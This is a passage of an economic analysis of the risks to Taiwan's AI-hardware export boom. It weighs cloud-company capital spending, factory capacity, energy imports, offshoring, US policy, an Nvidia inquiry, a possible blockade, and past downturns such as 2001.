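### Will the cloud companies keep spending more?

Exports grow only if the cloud companies' spending grows. If a company buys $50 billion of servers in 2026 and another $50 billion in 2027, its purchases help keep Taiwan's exports high but add nothing to export growth in 2027.

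The four largest companies spent over $210 billion from July to September 2026, by Fitzgerald's count. Four quarters at that pace would come to at least $840 billion, about 15 percent more than the $720 billion to $740 billion they plan for 2026. The companies could therefore keep their spending at that level and still support growth in 2027 close to DGBAS's forecast. They will probably announce their 2027 plans with their results in late January and early February. Those plans should be a better guide to Taiwan's exports in the second half of 2027 than any month's orders.

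How the companies pay matters because some sources of money are steadier than others. A cloud company can buy servers with cash from its advertising, shopping or software business, which rarely falls suddenly. Once spending exceeds that cash, the company has to borrow or sell shares, and the pace of spending then depends on lenders and investors, who can change their minds within a week. Chang's report that the four companies' cash flow is under scrutiny suggests that they are getting closer to that point. Smaller cloud firms and AI developers, which rent much of the new capacity, already depend on outside money.

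Suppliers have begun to provide a little of that money. TSMC's board agreed on 10 November to buy up to $500 million of shares in each of two AI developers, Anthropic and OpenAI, according to Ripple, a news service of the Taiwanese site yam. When a supplier funds the companies that ultimately use its products, some of its orders depend partly on its own money. The combined amount is small, though, at about 2 percent of TSMC's revenue for one quarter.

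Demand was still growing quickly in mid-2026. Nvidia's data center revenue rose 117 percent to $89 billion in the quarter that ended on 26 July, and the company forecast total revenue of about $108 billion for the next quarter, up from $96.2 billion. When fears of an AI bubble shook stock markets in the summer, Tsai replied that Taiwanese suppliers were optimistic and that TSMC had raised both its sales forecast and its investment budget. This is reasonable evidence about demand over the next few quarters but weaker evidence about 2028, because suppliers know what their customers have ordered but not whether those customers will earn the money back.

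### Can Taiwan make much more?

Shortages also limit growth. Manufacturing output rose 20.2 percent in September, according to the Ministry of Economic Affairs (2026), while export orders rose 62.4 percent. Higher prices and work in foreign factories can fill some of that gap. But if factories can add only about a fifth to their output each year, export values can't keep growing at 50 or 60 percent unless prices keep rising or factories keep moving to more expensive products.

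TSMC's 13 planned plants for chips and packaging in Taiwan will raise the limit gradually, as each one takes years to build and equip.

A shortage gives Taiwan some protection against a fall in demand. If one customer cancels, TSMC can offer the production slot to the next in the queue, and exports hardly change. But the queue may be shorter than it looks. Buyers who fear a shortage may order more than they need, or order the same part from several suppliers, and then cancel when supply improves. No published figure shows how much of the $123.8 billion in October orders is excess or duplicated.

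### Electricity and imported fuel

Chip factories run day and night, and even a brief power cut can ruin wafers that have been in production for weeks. TSMC alone uses about a tenth of Taiwan's electricity, and its new plants will need more. Taiwan imports well over 90% of its energy. It shut its last working nuclear reactor in May 2025, which left it more dependent on liquefied natural gas, and it can store at most about two weeks' supply of that gas.

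Taiwan's exports set records in 2026 despite expensive fuel. KGI's April note attributes a rise in world oil prices to the war between the United States and Iran, and import prices for mineral products were 58 percent higher in October than a year earlier. In August, imports of mineral products classed as raw materials rose by $1.69 billion while exports rose by $23.97 billion, so Taiwan could easily afford the increase. A physical interruption to fuel supplies would be much more serious than high prices, because chip factories cannot do without a steady supply.

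Electricity limits the buyers too. 何 reports that land and power for data centers in the United States are becoming more expensive, and that slow permits may make American companies more careful about investing. A cloud company has little reason to accept racks that it can't power. Microsoft, for example, has already cut its 2026 plan by $5 billion because other firms were late with capacity. Such delays would push exports from one year into the next rather than cancel them, at least while the companies still want the servers.

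### Production moving abroad

Taiwan's exports could fall even if Taiwanese firms won every order, because the firms could do more of the work in Mexico or the United States. The trade agreement with Washington encourages this shift, and the broad chip tariff that Commerce Secretary Lutnick has announced would encourage it further.

Mexico was already a major market for Taiwan's exports before the 2026 boom. The Taipei Times reports that Taiwan's shipments to Mexico almost quadrupled in September 2025, to $3.69 billion, making it Taiwan's third-largest market that month.

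Moving more assembly abroad would reduce Taiwan's exports only slightly. If the share of orders that firms fill from foreign factories rose from September's 49.3 percent back to the 52.2 percent of a year earlier, about $3.6 billion of October's orders would move abroad. Taiwan would still export the processors, which make up most of the value. In the earlier example of a $3 million rack with $2.16 million of processors, moving assembly abroad reduces Taiwan's exports by 28 percent. The same reduction on $3.6 billion of orders would be about $1 billion a month, or 1 percent of October's exports.

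Moving chipmaking abroad would cost Taiwan far more, but it would take much longer. TSMC plans more than twice as many new plants at home as abroad, so this risk matters more for the 2030s than for 2027.

### US policy after the midterm elections

The Democrats won both houses of Congress in November 2026 and take control in January. 何 says the result adds to uncertainty about how fast the AI industry will grow. In its 27 November forecast, DGBAS warns that the United States is widening its controls on AI exports and may regulate AI development more strictly.

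Stricter rules for AI developers or data centers could reduce the number of servers that American companies want, while export controls would restrict who may buy them. *Nvidia could face more scrutiny by new Congress in wake of spy* (Hess, 2026) reports that Congress is already advancing several bills to stop advanced American chips from reaching China. TSMC makes many of those chips, so Taiwan would lose sales too. But while chips are scarce, other buyers would probably take most of the chips China could not buy, and the effect on Taiwan's total exports would be small. The effect would be larger if the bills passed just as the shortage ended.

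New laws are also unlikely soon, because President Trump can veto bills and overriding a veto takes a two-thirds vote in both houses. Tariffs are a more immediate risk because the administration can change many of them without Congress.

### The inquiry into Nvidia

Nvidia designs the processors in most AI servers, so trouble at the company could affect Taiwan's export orders. On 8 November, its board said that independent directors would oversee an investigation into reports that a foreign intelligence effort had targeted the chief executive, Jensen Huang. The board said it had no reason to believe that national security or Nvidia's secrets had been compromised.

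Whether Nvidia followed American export rules could affect orders. CBS News' *A look at the investigations involving Nvidia, Jensen Huang and Megaspeed* (2026) reports that lawmakers and states are asking whether the company skirted the rules on its most advanced chips. These are allegations. On 1 December, no charges were public, and neither the FBI nor the Justice Department had confirmed an investigation, according to Public Trust Tracker's *Commerce Department's Megaspeed export-control inquiry and its transfer to the Justice Department* (2026).

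If the US government responded by checking Nvidia's foreign sales more strictly, shipments to some countries could slow. EconoTimes reports that a source at a Taiwanese packaging and testing firm told CNA, Taiwan's national news agency, that closer American scrutiny could affect the island's suppliers over the next six months. The source expected AI growth to continue in the longer term. Two other executives expected demand to hold, and Chang expected little effect on the wider supply chain.

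Their view is plausible for orders as a whole. Cloud companies that had trouble getting Nvidia's processors would look for others, such as AMD's or Google's, which TSMC also makes. Switching takes time because a new processor needs different boards and software, so Taiwan would be more likely to face a delay than a lasting loss. The first hard evidence will be November's export orders, which the economic ministry publishes later in December.

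### Conflict or blockade in the Taiwan Strait

China claims Taiwan as its territory and has not ruled out taking it by force. A war would stop most exports, and so could a blockade, even if no factory were attacked. Processors are light enough to leave by air, but gas, oil and most heavy materials come by sea, and chip factories could not run for long without them. At October's level, each month without exports would cost Taiwan about $97 billion in sales, and data centers everywhere would soon run short of new processors.

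China would suffer heavily as well. Together with Hong Kong, it bought $20.44 billion of goods from Taiwan in October, many of them chips that its own factories need. This gives Beijing an economic reason for restraint, but governments have gone to war against their economic interests before. Taiwan's exports kept growing through large Chinese military exercises around the island in 2025, so exercises don't frighten buyers away, but this is little guide to what would happen if China did anything worse.

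None of the forecasts for 2027 seems to allow for a blockade, and its probability can't be estimated reliably. The risk is already affecting trade, though more slowly than a blockade would, because it is one reason American officials want more chip factories outside Taiwan.

### How did earlier booms end?

Taiwan's exports last fell for a long period in 2022 and 2023. People had bought laptops, phones and other electronics during the pandemic, and manufacturers had ordered extra parts because chips were scarce. When shoppers bought less, the manufacturers used up their stocks before ordering more.

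Orders took two years to recover. The next table shows orders for the same month in each year. The 2022 value is calculated from the 4.6 percent fall in 2023.

| October | Export orders (billion US dollars) | Growth from a year earlier (percent) |
|---|---|---|
| 2022 | about 55.4 | – |
| 2023 | 52.9 | −4.6 |
| 2024 | 55.45 | 4.9 |
| 2025 | 69.37 | 25.1 |
| 2026 | 123.8 | 78.3 |

As before that downturn, chips and memory are scarce, prices are high, and buyers have a reason to order more than they need. But demand in 2026 depends on a few very large companies rather than on hundreds of millions of households, which in 2022 had just bought laptops and did not need more. These companies plan further ahead than households do and have raised their budgets during the year. Having so few buyers also makes Taiwan more exposed, since one company can cut billions of dollars of orders.

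The crash of 2001 may be the closer parallel. In the late 1990s, telephone and internet companies spent heavily on networks, much of it with borrowed money, because they expected traffic to grow very fast. Traffic did grow, but the companies' income didn't grow fast enough to repay the debt. The companies stopped buying equipment, and Taiwan's exports fell by about 17 percent in 2001. The largest cloud companies of 2026 are far more profitable than most of those firms were, but equipment suppliers can still lose orders even when the technology succeeds.

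A fall of the same size would at first look mild in the annual figures. If exports averaged 17 percent below October's level throughout 2027, they would total about $964 billion, still 3 percent more than in 2026. They would have to average 19 percent below October's level for the annual total to decline. The monthly figures would show the fall sooner, with exports dropping below their year-earlier level by August.

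If demand for AI hardware dropped, Taiwan would have less to fall back on than in late 2023, when growing server exports partly offset the decline in other exports. ICT products and electronic components made up 83 percent of exports in October 2026. If both fell by a fifth, exports of all other goods would have to roughly double to make up the loss.
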